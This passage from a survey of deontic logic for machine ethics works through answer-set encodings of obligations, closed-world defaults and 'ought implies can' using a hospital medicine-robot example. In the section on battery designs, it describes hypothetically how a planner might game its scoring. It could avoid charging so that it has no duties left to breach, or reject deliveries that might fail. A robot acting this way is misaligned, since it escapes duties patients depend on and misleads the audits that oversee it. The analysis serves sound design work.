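An externalist could use the calculus's desire operator to write a different rule, under which a duty produces an intention only if the robot desires to fulfil its duties. Engineers could then remove that desire to test what the robot judges to be obligatory without having it act, whereas under R14 they would have to change the logic itself.

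However, R14 differs from internalism in two ways. It produces an intention, whereas many internalists claim only that a moral judgement brings some motivation, which other motives may outweigh. It also requires the obligation to be real. Suppose the hospital has withdrawn norm 1 but the robot has not received the update. The robot still judges that it ought to deliver, but R14 no longer gives it the intention. For an internalist, a mistaken moral judgement should motivate just as much as a correct one. The requirement is also hard to implement, because a robot can check whether a duty is real only by consulting its own information.

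The smaller calculus of Govindarajulu and colleagues comes closer to internalism. If an agent believes p and believes O(q | p), it has q as a goal, whether or not the obligation exists. No rule derives actions from goals, so the agent can have a goal and fail to pursue it, and contrary duties can produce contrary goals without a contradiction. The planner must then choose between them.

### Robots with weak wills

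Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting against one's own judgement about what one ought to do. R13 and R14 rule this out for duties to act, but Bringsjord, Govindarajulu, Daniel Thero and Mei Si wrote about it in *Akratic Robots and the Computational Logic Thereof* (2014). *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* describes akrasia as giving in to a temptation to violate moral principles, and cites the 2014 work as an example of what dialects of the calculus can formalize. With R13 and R14 as printed, a robot could give in to the temptation to open a forbidden cabinet, because that violates a prohibition, but it could not knowingly neglect a duty to make a delivery.

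Suppose the medicine robot believes that it ought to be at a bedside at nine, but goes to the charging station because its software gives charging a higher priority. To represent this, a builder has to drop or weaken one of the two rules. If she drops R13, the robot intends to deliver the medicine but fails to do so. If she keeps R13 but weakens R14 so that a duty produces only a goal, the robot may never form the intention, because charging takes priority over that goal.

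The missed delivery looks the same from outside in both cases, but the faults are in different places. Engineers should examine the component that carries out plans in the first case and the component that chooses them in the second. They can tell the cases apart only if the log records goals and intentions separately.

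## Programming obligations as rules and treating missing information as false

Two of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions on an action are met when a prover fails to find a proof, so missing premises can count in the action's favour. Logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules, routinely use failed proofs in this way. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) recommend these programs for ethical machines because people can easily understand the rules. But a robot that runs on such rules needs a policy for blank records, which a single word in a rule can set.

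### The allergy program

Suppose the hospital lets the robot give a prescribed dose if the patient is not known to be allergic. An engineer could write:

```
may_give :- prescribed, not allergic.
prescribed.
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". A line without ":-" states a fact. The word "not" is negation as failure, so "not allergic" holds when the program cannot derive "allergic". A minus sign is explicit negation, so "-allergic" means the patient is definitely not allergic, and it needs its own support, such as a nurse's note.

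The solver returns answer sets, each of which is one coherent set of conclusions. To check by hand whether a consistent set of statements is an answer set:

1. Delete every rule that contains "not p" for some p in the set.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.
3. Check that the set satisfies the rules that are left, and that no smaller part of it does.

Suppose the record has no entry for allergies, and take the set {prescribed, may_give}. Step 1 deletes nothing, and step 2 shortens the rule to "may_give :- prescribed". The set satisfies both this rule and the fact "prescribed", and no smaller subset does, so it is an answer set. The set {prescribed, allergic} is not an answer set, because step 1 deletes the rule and the remaining fact supports only "prescribed", so nothing supports "allergic".

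A stricter engineer would replace "not allergic" with "-allergic":

```
may_give :- prescribed, -allergic.
```

The two programs differ only when the record is blank:

| Patient's record | Rule with "not allergic" | Rule with "-allergic" |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy recorded | no permission | no permission |
| Allergy denied | may give | may give |
| Blank | may give | no permission |

Under the first rule, the robot loses its permission when somebody records an allergy. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which cannot happen in SDL.

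### What the stricter rule costs

In a hypothetical ward, 40 patients are due the same drug. Three have a recorded allergy, 25 are recorded as not allergic, and 12 have blank records. A program that treats a blank record as no allergy gives 37 doses, while a stricter program that requires a record of no allergy gives 25. If one of the 12 patients with blank records has an unrecorded allergy, the stricter program blocks one dangerous dose and 11 safe ones.

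Whether this is a good trade depends on the drug. Eleven delayed doses of an antibiotic could do more harm than one allergic reaction, while eleven delayed doses of a mild painkiller probably would not. The hospital may therefore want different rules for different drugs.

It can also add a rule for blank records:

```
ask_nurse :- prescribed, not allergic, not -allergic.
```

The last two conditions are both true only when the program can derive neither the allergy nor its absence. Adding this rule to the stricter program replaces the twelve blocked deliveries with twelve questions, which take nurses time to answer.

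One more line would undo the stricter rule completely:

```
-allergic :- not allergic.
```

This line applies the closed-world assumption to allergies, so a patient with no recorded allergy is treated as having none. An engineer might add it so that nurses don't have to enter "no allergy" for each patient. The robot then delivers 37 doses again, although the delivery rule still seems to require evidence that the patient isn't allergic. An auditor who finds "-allergic" in a rule should therefore check whether a nurse entered that information or a line like this one generated it.

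### Closed worlds for facts and closed worlds for norms

The closed-world assumption is reasonable when a record is complete, as the robot's log of the drawers it has opened probably is. A list of allergies is rarely complete, because a patient may never have taken the drug before.

A builder can make the same assumption about norms. Cabalar (2022), in *Deontic ASP*, shows the choice with two rules for parking a car:

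```
park :- not -can_park.
park :- can_park.
```

Under the first rule, a driver parks if there is no evidence of a prohibition. Under the second, she parks only if there is evidence of a permission. Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre (2023), in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, describe two general policies that a builder can adopt for any list of actions:

- Whatever the code does not explicitly forbid is permitted.
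- Whatever the code does not explicitly permit is forbidden.

The hospital's norms don't mention the lift, so the first policy permits the robot to use it and the second forbids it. Both policies create a norm where there was none, whereas weak permission is only the absence of a prohibition.

The permissive policy is attractive for citizens, who have an interest in being left alone where no law applies. A medicine robot has no such interest, so the case for letting it do whatever nobody has banned has to rest on the drawbacks of a robot that keeps stopping to ask.

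Closing the world of norms can also bring back a closed world of facts. Suppose the hospital writes its allergy policy as a ban and adds the permissive policy:

```
forbidden :- allergic.
permitted :- not forbidden.
```

If the record is blank, the solver cannot derive the ban, so it derives the permission, even though neither rule contains "not allergic". The same happens whenever a fact that could trigger a ban is missing. An engineer can keep the permissive policy but write the ban as "forbidden :- not -allergic", so that it applies until somebody rules out the allergy.

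### Lying to a murderer

In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) wrote three ethical theories as answer-set programs. He applied each to a dispute between Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant about whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding.

In the Aristotelian program, you may perform an action that achieves your goal and is not unjust, and injustice depends on how bad the action's worst consequence is. A lie or a murder counts as worse than anything it isn't listed as better than. Since no line compares the two, each comes out worse than the other. The program still produces answer sets, half containing the lie and half containing the truth, which would help the murderer. When Ganascia adds a line that makes a lie better than a murder, only the lie remains.

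The Kantian program lets you adopt a rule only if everybody could adopt it. A person counts as trustworthy unless the program derives that they accept lying, so people whose principles are unknown count as trustworthy. The program also requires at least one trustworthy person. If you claim a right to lie, everybody has it and nobody is trustworthy, so you have to tell the truth. As printed, the rule that checks this has an extra "not" and would favour universal lying, but Ganascia's explanation makes the intention clear.

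In Constant's theory, you owe the truth only to people who deserve it. The program treats a questioner as deserving the truth unless telling it would lead to something worse than a lie. It therefore lies to the murderer without needing a line of code that ranks lies above murders. But if nobody has entered the fact that the truth will lead to a murder, the program tells the murderer where your friend is.

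Ganascia hopes that rules with exceptions can reconcile moral generalism, which bases ethics on general principles, with moral particularism, which holds that only particular cases can ground it. Constant's program does combine a general duty with exceptions, but a particularist could object that somebody had to write the test for an exception in advance, which particularists doubt anyone can do.

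### Unrecorded events and unlisted side effects

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, wrote a simplified event calculus as an answer-set program. They added a model of causality for reasoning about an agent's responsibility, and tested it on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect. A later framework by the same team, *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d'évaluation d'actions selon différents principes éthiques*, divides an ethical decision into steps and represents them with four interdependent kinds of model.

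Programs of this kind usually use negation as failure to implement the assumption that states persist. If a visitor takes a dose from the bedside table and nobody records it, the program concludes that the dose is still there. It also cannot attribute responsibility to the visitor, because it has no record of the event.

Dyoub and colleagues describe an answer-set model that calculates the weight of an event by subtracting its weighted bad ramifications from its weighted good ones. A ramification that nobody listed adds nothing to either sum, so an unstudied side effect counts as harmless.

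Luís Moniz Pereira, Ari Saptawijaya and co-authors built three systems, ACORDA, Probabilistic EPA and QUALM. According to Dyoub and colleagues, they cover moral permissibility, double and triple effect, and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). Their techniques include probabilistic logic programming and abduction, in which a program makes assumptions to fill in missing information. The survey doesn't describe how these systems treat blank records, but abduction in general offers an alternative to the two allergy rules. If the engineer declares "allergic" as something the solver may assume, the program with "not allergic" has two answer sets for a blank record, one with an allergy and no permission, and one with the permission. A cautious robot gives the dose only if every answer set permits it, so the twelve patients don't get their medicine. A bold robot needs only one answer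 set that permits it.

### Obligations that the solver can derive

Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre's deontic equilibrium logic adds O(p) and F(p) as statements alongside p. Rules can derive them like any other conclusion, and both kinds of negation apply to them. "not F(l)" means there is no evidence of a ban on the lift, and "-F(l)" means the robot has explicit permission to take it.

The logic also separates a breach from a lack of information about compliance. Suppose the program has derived O(d), the duty to deliver:

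| What the program has derived | Status of the duty |
|---|---|
| d | fulfilled |
| -d | violated |
| neither | undetermined |

The hospital has to decide whether the audit should count an undetermined duty as a breach. If it does, a robot that delivered every dose will be marked in breach when its log is broken. Otherwise, the audit will never find a breach by a robot that has stopped logging.

Conditional duties need similar care. In this logic, the conditional obligation O(r | d) abbreviates two rules:

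- O(r) holds if d holds.
- O(r) also holds if O(d) holds and the program cannot derive -d.

The second rule is a defeasible form of deontic detachment, which derives one duty from another. Cabalar and colleagues apply it to a cottage where fences are forbidden and anyone without a fence must not put up a mailbox on the street. If nobody knows whether there is a fence, the mailbox is forbidden too. For the medicine robot, the same rule produces a duty to record the dose as given while the program has no information about the delivery. A planner that acts on this duty alone will make a false entry. An engineer can avoid this by using only the first rule for norm 2. The second rule suits preparations better, such as "if you deliver the dose, bring a glass of water".

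Whether conflicting norms make a program inconsistent depends on which facts the solver can derive. A program with both O(d) and F(d) has no answer set as long as the solver can derive neither d nor -d. Once it can derive one of them, the program is consistent again, with one norm fulfilled and the other violated.

Cabalar and Moar's *deolingo* implements this logic by translating norms into rules for a standard solver. A user can choose between two commands for actions that nobody has forbidden. With "permitted by default", the permission appears in the output, where it looks the same as one the hospital entered. With "permitted implicitly", the program only checks that it cannot derive a ban. The program can also print the chain of rules behind a conclusion in ordinary English if the engineer has annotated them, so an auditor can trace a permission to its source. *Tackling Temporal Deontic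 Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, by Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, extends the logic to norms about time.

### Obligations as constraints

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in the s(CASP) Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming*, take a different approach. They turn each norm into an integrity constraint, a line that rejects answer sets and derives nothing. O(d) becomes:

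```
:- not d.
```

This line has nothing before ":-", so it rejects every answer set that lacks d. Gupta and colleagues offer it as a solution to Jørgensen's dilemma because a constraint has no truth value but still affects which conclusions are acceptable.

Their translation uses both negations. A negation in front of a modal operator becomes "not", and one in front of a proposition becomes a minus sign. Three kinds of norm then have these effects:

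| Norm | Constraint | Answer set contains p | Contains -p | Contains neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(p) | `:- not p.` | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| F(p) | `:- not -p.` | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| P(p) | `:- -p.` | accepted | rejected | accepted |

The last row has an odd result. If the robot has permission to take the lift but takes the stairs and logs that it did not use the lift, the constraint for P(l) rejects the answer set. The robot therefore has no acceptable way to record that it declined a permission. In this table, permission differs from obligation only when the program has no information about whether the robot took the lift.

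Gupta and colleagues point out that if the solver may assume p or its negation, P(p) accepts two answer sets, one with p and one with neither p nor its negation. They take this to fit the idea that p is possible. This doesn't help a robot that keeps a full log. If permission *not* to take the lift is translated in the same way, as ":- l", then this constraint and the one for permission to take the lift together reject both taking it and not taking it, so only a robot with no information about its own route would comply.

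They also write permissions as default rules. In their example, a car's maximum speed is the speed limit unless the car is a police car, which may drive at any safe speed. This version avoids that problem because it widens the range of acceptable speeds without rejecting anything.

### One constraint for two conditionals

Gupta and colleagues translate both O(d → r) and d → O(r), which have different consequences in SDL, as:

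```
:- d, not r.
```

This line rejects any answer set in which the robot delivers but does not record. Merging the two formulas is convenient for norm 2, because the engineer can no longer pick the wrong one. But an auditor can't tell from the program whether the hospital meant that an ideal robot never delivers without recording or that delivery creates a duty to record.

The merger also shows that the program doesn't represent the duty as something that can come into existence. The solver derives facts and then discards the answer sets that break a constraint, but it never derives O(r). To find out what the robot ought to do, an engineer has to look for statements that appear in every acceptable answer set, and these include plain facts. If the patient is in bed, "the patient is in bed" appears alongside "the robot delivers the dose".

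Gupta and colleagues see it as an advantage that constraints cannot be used to derive conclusions, because the solver then never infers that people do what they ought to do. For the same reason, they reject rules such as "d :- not -d", which would make the program infer that the robot had delivered whenever the log was blank.

But some duties depend on others. In one of their examples, anyone in a hazardous area must wear a protective suit, and anyone who is required to wear a suit must evacuate when the alarm goes off. Since no rule can derive "required to wear a suit", they translate it as "wearing a suit":

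```
:- hazardous_area, not suit.
:- suit, alarm, not evacuate.
```

They say that the program handles the example correctly, and it does for people who wear their suits. But if somebody has no suit and the program excuses them from wearing one, using the method described next, the second constraint doesn't apply to them, so they have no duty to evacuate.

### Switching off a broken duty

A plain constraint cannot represent a breach. If the robot has failed to deliver, ":- not d" rejects every answer set and the solver returns nothing. This is the problem of the stop sign that no car can ignore. Gupta and colleagues therefore attach a condition that switches the constraint off:

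```
excused :- not d, not excused.
```

If another rule or fact supports "excused", this line has no effect. If nothing else supports it and d is missing, the line makes "excused" true if it is not true, which no answer set can satisfy. The robot must therefore deliver unless something excuses it. The constraint ":- not d, not excused" has the same effect and is simpler.

This works well for genuine exceptions. In one example, you must not eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you must. Being served asparagus cancels the first norm, which otherwise still applies.

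For Chisholm's paradox, they use the breach itself as the excuse. With the robot in place of Jones, the program is:

```
-d :- not d, not -d.
:- d, not r.
:- -d, not -r.
-d.
```

The last line specifies that the robot does not deliver. If the solver may assume r or -r, the only acceptable answer set is {-d, -r}, so the robot correctly leaves the record blank, and the program produces no contradiction.

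However, norm 1 no longer has any effect. If the last line is removed and the solver can assume either that the robot delivers or that it doesn't, there are two acceptable answer sets, {d, r} and {-d, -r}. Gupta and colleagues report the same pair for Jones. Nothing marks the first set as better, so a planner could choose to skip the delivery.

One can test this further by replacing norm 1 with its opposite, "do not deliver", in the form that they use for a ban on dogs:

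```
d :- not -d, not d.
```

Both versions accept the same two answer sets and reject only those that leave open whether the robot delivers, so a duty to deliver and a ban on delivering have become the same requirement.

Gupta and colleagues also give a version that partly answers this objection by adding a separate statement, "ignore_obligation", which follows if Jones does not go. This statement appears only in the answer set with the breach, so it records the breach, and an engineer could tell the solver to avoid it. Doing so requires a preference among answer sets, such as the weighted constraints in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Ciabattoni, Eiter and Hatschka, 2023). Gupta and colleagues say that their programs already encode the preference, but this program does not.

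Their treatment of Forrester's gentle murderer has the same structure. Any acceptable answer set with a killing must contain a gentle killing, and answer sets without a killing are acceptable too.

### Sartre's student and the debtor

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who felt bound both to join the French resistance and to stay with his mother. Gupta and colleagues let each choice excuse him from the other:

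```
join :- not stay, not join.
stay :- not join, not stay.
:- stay, join.
```

If the solver may assume either choice, there are two acceptable answer sets, one where he joins and one where he stays. He may do either, but not both or neither. Nothing in the answer set where he joins indicates that he had a duty to stay.

In another puzzle, a man has a duty to repay ten dollars tonight but has just gambled away all his money. Their program is:

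```
broke :- not pay, not broke.
:- broke, pay.
broke.
```

The program removes the man's duty to pay when he is broke, in line with the principle that ought implies can. The program would be the same if he had been robbed, because it doesn't include why he is broke. Under such a rule, a robot that drained its battery by giving rides to children would be excused from its deliveries, just like one with a faulty charger.

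Cabalar and colleagues reject withdrawing a norm once it is broken, which leads to what they call the "drowning problem". If the ban on fences disappears when somebody builds one, no violation remains from which to derive the fine. In their logic, the prohibition F(p) stays in the answer set alongside p, so a rule can use both to derive an obligation to pay the fine.

Gupta and colleagues' longest example suggests how they might respond. Jones borrows Smith's car and has to return it by noon, but he falls ill at 8:00 and returns it at 14:00. The solver records the missed deadline as "fail_to_return_by_noon" and traces it to the illness. But if Jones is healthy and simply forgets, nothing supports "fail_to_return_by_noon", and the constraint rejects the only possible answer set. A hospital using this design would get a clear report when a failure was excused, but an empty result whenever someone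 was negligent. An engineer could add negligence to the list of excuses, but the norm would then permit it.

### Ross's letter

In their version of Ross's paradox, Gupta and colleagues start from a duty to mail a letter and the premise that a mailed letter is posted or burned. Their program is:

```
:- not mail.
post :- mail.
burn :- mail.
```

If somebody mails the letter, the solver derives both "post" and "burn", because each has its own rule. The premise, however, has an "or". Many answer-set solvers accept "or" before the ":-" and would return one answer set where the letter is posted and another where it is burned.

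Gupta and colleagues answer that the third rule has no basis, since burning a letter is not a way of mailing it, and conclude that Ross's paradox isn't really a paradox. They are right that no sensible programmer would enter the rule. But nobody enters it in SDL either, because there the disjunction follows from logic alone.

Their method supports a better answer than the one they give. The constraint for norm 1, ":- not d", cannot produce new constraints, so the solver never derives a duty to deliver the dose or throw it away. If an engineer adds that duty by hand, as ":- not d, not b", it rules out only outcomes that norm 1 already rules out.

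For the Good Samaritan paradox, they suggest a conditional reading like Castañeda and Tomberlin's. They write it as ":- rob, not help", which doesn't require a robbery.

### One example with two policies for missing information

In the car example, Jones must also return the car with the battery as full as he found it, unless the battery needs replacing. Gupta and colleagues give two versions of the program. In the shorter one, the duty depends on this rule:

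```
-ignore_battery_level :- -needBatteryChange.
```

In the longer one, which names the people and the car, the rule in effect is:

```
-ignore_battery_level :- not needBatteryChange.
```

If nobody has checked the battery, Jones has no duty to recharge the car under the first version, because nobody has established that the battery is sound. Under the second version he has the duty, because nobody has established that the battery needs replacing. The two rules differ in the same way as the two allergy rules, but here the closed-world assumption makes the program stricter. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the word "not" alone whether a program is cautious, and has to run each rule with the fact missing.

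## Requiring that every obligation can be fulfilled

In one of Gupta and colleagues' programs, a man who has gambled away his money no longer has to repay his debt, because the code treats being broke as an excuse. A builder can excuse every impossible duty at once by adding the principle that ought implies can as an axiom:

O(p) → ◇p

The symbol ◇p means that p is still possible. The axiom is equivalent to its contrapositive, ¬◇p → ¬O(p), so if p is no longer possible, it is not obligatory. If the medicine robot's battery is flat and it can no longer deliver the dose, it has no duty to deliver it.

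In a prover, however, the axiom may not release the robot. If the pharmacist has entered O(d) as a premise and delivery is impossible, the prover has O(d) from the code and ¬O(d) from the axiom. It can derive anything from this contradiction, so the axiom makes the code inconsistent without removing the obligation. To release the robot, the engineer has to write norm 1 as a conditional, ◇d → O(d), or as a defeasible rule that is overridden when delivery is impossible.

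### Ten readings of "can"

Van Berkel and Lyon collect ten versions of the principle that ought implies can from the philosophical literature and state them with the operator [i], where [i]p means that agent i sees to it that p. They treat a moment as a set of worlds that could still become actual. Each of an agent's choices narrows this set to a smaller group, and [i]p is true if p holds in every world in the group agent i has chosen. ◇p is true if p holds in at least one world in the whole set. Oᵢ(p) means that it ought to be the case for agent i that p, which is weaker than saying that agent i has a duty to bring p about.

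The last column shows what each reading requires of the agent's ideal worlds. An ideal choice is one that leads only to ideal worlds.

| Ought implies | Formula | Condition on the ideal worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | Oᵢ(p) → ¬Oᵢ(¬p) | There is at least one |
| Actual possibility | Oᵢ(p) → ◇p | There is at least one, and all are available now |
| Ability | Oᵢ(p) → ◇[i]p | All are available now, and there is an ideal choice |
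| Violability* | Oᵢ(p) → ◇¬p | None |
| Refrainability* | Oᵢ(p) → ◇[i]¬[i]p | None |
| Opportunity* | Oᵢ(p) → (◇p ∧ ◇¬p) | There is at least one, and all are available now |
| Ability and opportunity* | Oᵢ(p) → (◇[i]p ∧ ◇p ∧ ◇¬p) | All are available now, and there is an ideal choice |
| Control* | Oᵢ(p) → (◇[i]p ∧ ◇[i]¬p) | All are available now, and there is an ideal choice |
| Normative possibility | Oᵢ(p) → Oᵢ(◇p) | None |
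| Normative ability | Oᵢ(p) → Oᵢ(◇[i]p) | Every ideal world belongs to an ideal choice |

The starred readings need a restriction because the logic keeps necessitation and so contains duties that nobody can break, such as the duty to deliver or not deliver. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore apply these readings only to obligations that can be violated, and apply control only to those whose violation the agent itself can ensure. This makes violability true by definition, and they admit that the solution may look ad hoc.

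Four of the readings give different answers for the medicine robot. Suppose the patient's door is locked at nine. The robot can go to the door or stay where it is, and a nurse can unlock the door or not.

**Logical possibility** requires only that the robot's duties be consistent, so if it has a duty to deliver, it can't also have a duty *not* to deliver. It would still have the duty to deliver even if the door were locked or its battery were flat.

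The robot keeps the duty under **actual possibility** too, because it delivers in one of the four possible outcomes, when it goes and the nurse unlocks the door. It would lose the duty if its battery were flat.

If "can" means **ability**, the robot has no duty to deliver even with a full battery, because the nurse may leave the door locked and so none of the robot's choices guarantees a delivery. Most deliveries depend on somebody else in this way. An engineer who adopts this reading should give the robot duties it can fulfil by itself, such as going to the door and calling the nurse.

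**Control** is stricter still, since it requires that the agent be able both to guarantee the outcome and to prevent it. Suppose the door is open and the robot's duty is that the patient gets the dose by ten. The robot can guarantee this by going. But if it stays, the nurse may bring the dose, so the robot cannot guarantee that the patient goes without. Under Control, the robot therefore has no duty here, and a hospital that assigned a backup nurse would release it. Van Berkel and Lyon, who trace this reading to the philosopher Michael Stocker, suggest that it may be too strong.

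### Readings that come built in

SDL includes axiom D, the first reading in the table, so anyone who chooses SDL accepts that ought implies logical possibility. Horty's utilitarian logic, which derives duties from the actions that no other action dominates, also assumes that agents can fulfil their duties. Its ideal worlds are always among those available now, so it cannot represent a duty that is consistent but currently impossible. Van Berkel and Lyon drop this requirement from their weakest logics, so O(d) can be true while ◇d is false.

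Accepting some readings commits one to others. Ability implies actual possibility, because a choice that guarantees p leads to worlds where p holds. Actual possibility in turn implies logical possibility:

1. Suppose an agent has contrary duties, Oᵢ(p) and Oᵢ(¬p).
2. The two combine into Oᵢ(p ∧ ¬p).
3. By actual possibility, ◇(p ∧ ¬p), which is false.

Line 2 uses the rule that joins two duties into one, and a defender of moral dilemmas may reject that rule.

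Normative possibility, the reading on which a duty ought to be possible, follows from inheritance, because p entails ◇p and so O(p) entails O(◇p). Normative ability is independent of the first three readings in the table, so a builder can accept it and reject them, or the reverse. Van Berkel and Lyon show that logical possibility does not imply normative ability by searching for a proof and turning the failed search into a counterexample with four worlds. They leave automating such searches to future work.

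### A robot that lets its battery run down

Suppose the robot has a dose to deliver at nine. At 8:15 it gives rides to children when it should be charging, and by 8:40 the battery is flat. It cannot deliver at nine, and the inability is its own doing. The builder has at least three ways to handle this:

| | The duty vanishes | The duty lapses, with a breach recorded at 8:15 | The duty stands, marked unachievable |
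|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's goal at nine | None | None | Find someone else to deliver |
| Log, if the robot skipped charging | Empty | Breach at 8:15 | Unfulfilled duty at nine |
| Log, if the charger was faulty | Empty | Empty | Unfulfilled duty at nine |
| Can the robot avoid a duty by skipping charging? | Yes | No | No |

The first design follows from the axiom if the reasoner checks only what is possible at the time of the query. It keeps the planner from attempting the impossible, but it also rewards the robot for letting its battery run out. This can happen even if the planner isn't designed to evade obligations. If it minimises breaches and energy use, it will favour never charging, because a robot without power can't fulfil its obligations and so, under this design, has none to breach.

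In the second design, the reasoner compares what the robot could do before and after each choice. If a choice makes a duty impossible to fulfil, and another choice would have kept it possible, the log records a breach at the time of the choice. The planner can then avoid a breach by charging the robot at 8:15, and engineers can see which decision caused the failure. The robot has no duty at nine, so this design is compatible with "ought implies can".

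The comparison still misses some negligence. Suppose the robot skips charging, leaving just enough power for the direct route, and then the lift breaks down. The log shows no breach because the breakdown, rather than the robot's choice, made delivery impossible, although a careful robot would have kept a reserve. The log also shows no breach if the prescription arrives at 8:50, because the robot had no duty to deliver it at 8:15. The hospital can cover both cases by adding the norm "keep enough charge for a full round". Normative ability generalizes that norm by turning every duty to deliver into a requirement that the robot be able to deliver.

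The third design needs a logic without the ability and actual possibility readings, such as SDL. The patient still needs the medicine, and a duty that remains in force can prompt the robot to call a nurse. The engineer must avoid passing d itself to the planner, which would otherwise retry forever or return no plan. The mark also doesn't show whether the robot is to blame, because a robot with a faulty charger gets the same entry as one that gave rides. If the hospital scores robots by unfulfilled duties, a planner that can choose its tasks may start rejecting any delivery that might fail.

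The second and third designs are compatible if the system stores their results separately. The nurses' list can show the outstanding dose until somebody delivers it, while the engineers' log shows the decision made at 8:15. This system uses two notions of duty, and only the one in the engineers' log satisfies the axiom.

### Arguments for and against the principle

Philosophers often cite Immanuel Kant in support of the principle. He wrote, "Duty commands nothing but what we can do" (quoted in Buckwalter and Turri's *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, 2015). Van Berkel and Lyon say it is open to debate which of the ten readings he would have accepted. Among recent philosophers, Peter Vranas defends a version close to the ability-and-opportunity reading and regards the principle as true by virtue of the concepts involved.

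One argument for the principle is that people ask what they ought to do in order to decide what to do, and nobody can decide to do what they know to be impossible. This argument supports the first two designs for the planner, but it has less force for an auditor, who judges a decision that somebody else has already made.

Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) reconstruct another argument, based on blame, in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*. Its premises are that nobody is to blame for failing to do what they cannot do, and that people ought to do only what they would be to blame for not doing. It follows that people ought to do only what they can do. Henne and colleagues point out that the first premise is weak because we do blame people who have made themselves unable to act.

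Cases of self-caused inability also raise the most natural objection to the principle itself, since it seems wrong that someone could escape a promise by making it impossible to keep. The principle alone doesn't have that result, because its defenders can say that the person did wrong earlier, when he made himself unable to keep the promise, just as the second design records a breach at 8:15. But they have to deny that he *still* ought to keep it, and critics find this hard to accept.

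The philosopher E. J. Lemmon challenged even the requirement of logical possibility, one of the weakest readings, because he thought that moral dilemmas place people under contrary duties. Jaakko Hintikka took the more moderate view that it *ought to be* that people can do whatever they are obliged to do. Van Berkel and Lyon derive a version of this for individual agents, Oᵢ(Oᵢ(p) → ◇[i]p), in a logic where all ideal worlds are available now and each belongs to an ideal choice. Applied to the hospital example, Hintikka's view implies that somebody ought to have prevented the flat battery, but that the duty to deliver remains.

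### What people say about impossible duties

If the principle is true because of what "ought" means, ordinary speakers should find it odd to say that someone ought to do the impossible. Buckwalter and Turri tested this in eight experiments with 846 people in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace. In one story, Walter promises to pick up Brown at the airport but has a serious car accident that day. Participants chose among four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Of those who read this version, 80% chose "obligated, but not physically able".

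The result was similar when a man paralysed since birth saw a girl drowning (95% said he ought to save her) and when no human could have swum fast enough to reach her (also 95%). In the last experiment, with 79 people, 85% of those asked about obligation said that Walter had one, but 97% of those asked about blame said that he was unable and not to blame. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that "ought implies can" is not part of commonsense morality, but that "blame implies can" may be.

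They also compared moral with legal duties, which matters for a hospital code. When a paralysed man could not save the girl, 78% said he still had a moral obligation to save her, but 74% said he had no legal one. This is weak evidence that people lose legal duties they cannot fulfil, because 61% said he had no legal duty even when he could swim.

In 2017, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa, in *Does ought imply can?*, argued that the wording had misled participants. "Obligated, but not able" may only mean that Walter had an obligation at first and later became unable to fulfil it. They gave the same story to 123 people in three versions:

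- With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able".
- With the order reversed to "not able, but obligated", 47.5% chose it.
- When the choice was between "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", with two further options on which Walter was able, 5% chose the first.

In a second study, they asked people what their answers meant. Of the 31 who chose "obligated, but not able" and agreed that Walter was literally unable, 23 said they did not mean that he was still obligated after the accident.

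Kurthy and colleagues then repeated four of the stories and asked whether the person was "still" obligated "under these circumstances". They also changed some details to make the inability clearer. The table shows the share of participants who attributed a duty:

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri | Kurthy and colleagues | Participants in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promised lift from the airport | 80% | 1% | 127 |
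| A paralysed safety worker and broken glass | 88–98% | 14% | 86 |
| A lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers | 93% | 21% | 42 |
| A suddenly paralysed man and a drowning girl | 88% | 27% | 41 |

When Kurthy and colleagues left the phrase "because he is unable" out of the story about broken glass, 84% of participants still denied the duty, compared with 88% when it was included. This suggests that the denials were mostly not due to the phrase. Some of the participants who did attribute a duty explained that the person should at least try, or should warn somebody, which are things he could do. Kurthy and colleagues did not repeat the case of the man paralysed since birth, where the answers cannot be explained by saying that he was obligated until he became unable.

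Their stories also involve people who are not at fault for their inability. Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, tested self-caused inability in three experiments. The study had 79 participants, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016). In the story, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon at a place half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way, and in the other he changes his mind and stays at home until 11:45.

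Henne and colleagues asked participants to rate whether, at 11:45, it was "still true" that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. 68% denied it when the car had broken down, but 60% agreed when he had stayed at home. The question specifies the time, so Kurthy and colleagues' explanation does not apply. In the second experiment, judgements about what a person ought to do were correlated with blame but not with ability. In the third, participants said that someone ought to do the impossible only if he had a moral duty to do it and was to blame for being unable to.

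Under this pattern, the robot would still have its duty at nine if it had skipped charging, but not if the charger was faulty. None of the three battery designs matches this pattern, because each treats the duty the same way in both cases.

The 60% result is good evidence against the claim that "ought" entails "can" by its meaning. Henne and colleagues compare this to the claim that "bachelor" entails "male". If most competent speakers accepted that Pat was a bachelor and not male, nobody would believe that entailment. Even Kurthy and colleagues accept that results about self-caused inability count against a conceptual entailment. "Ought" and "can" could still be linked more weakly, such as by a conversational implication that speakers drop when somebody is at fault.

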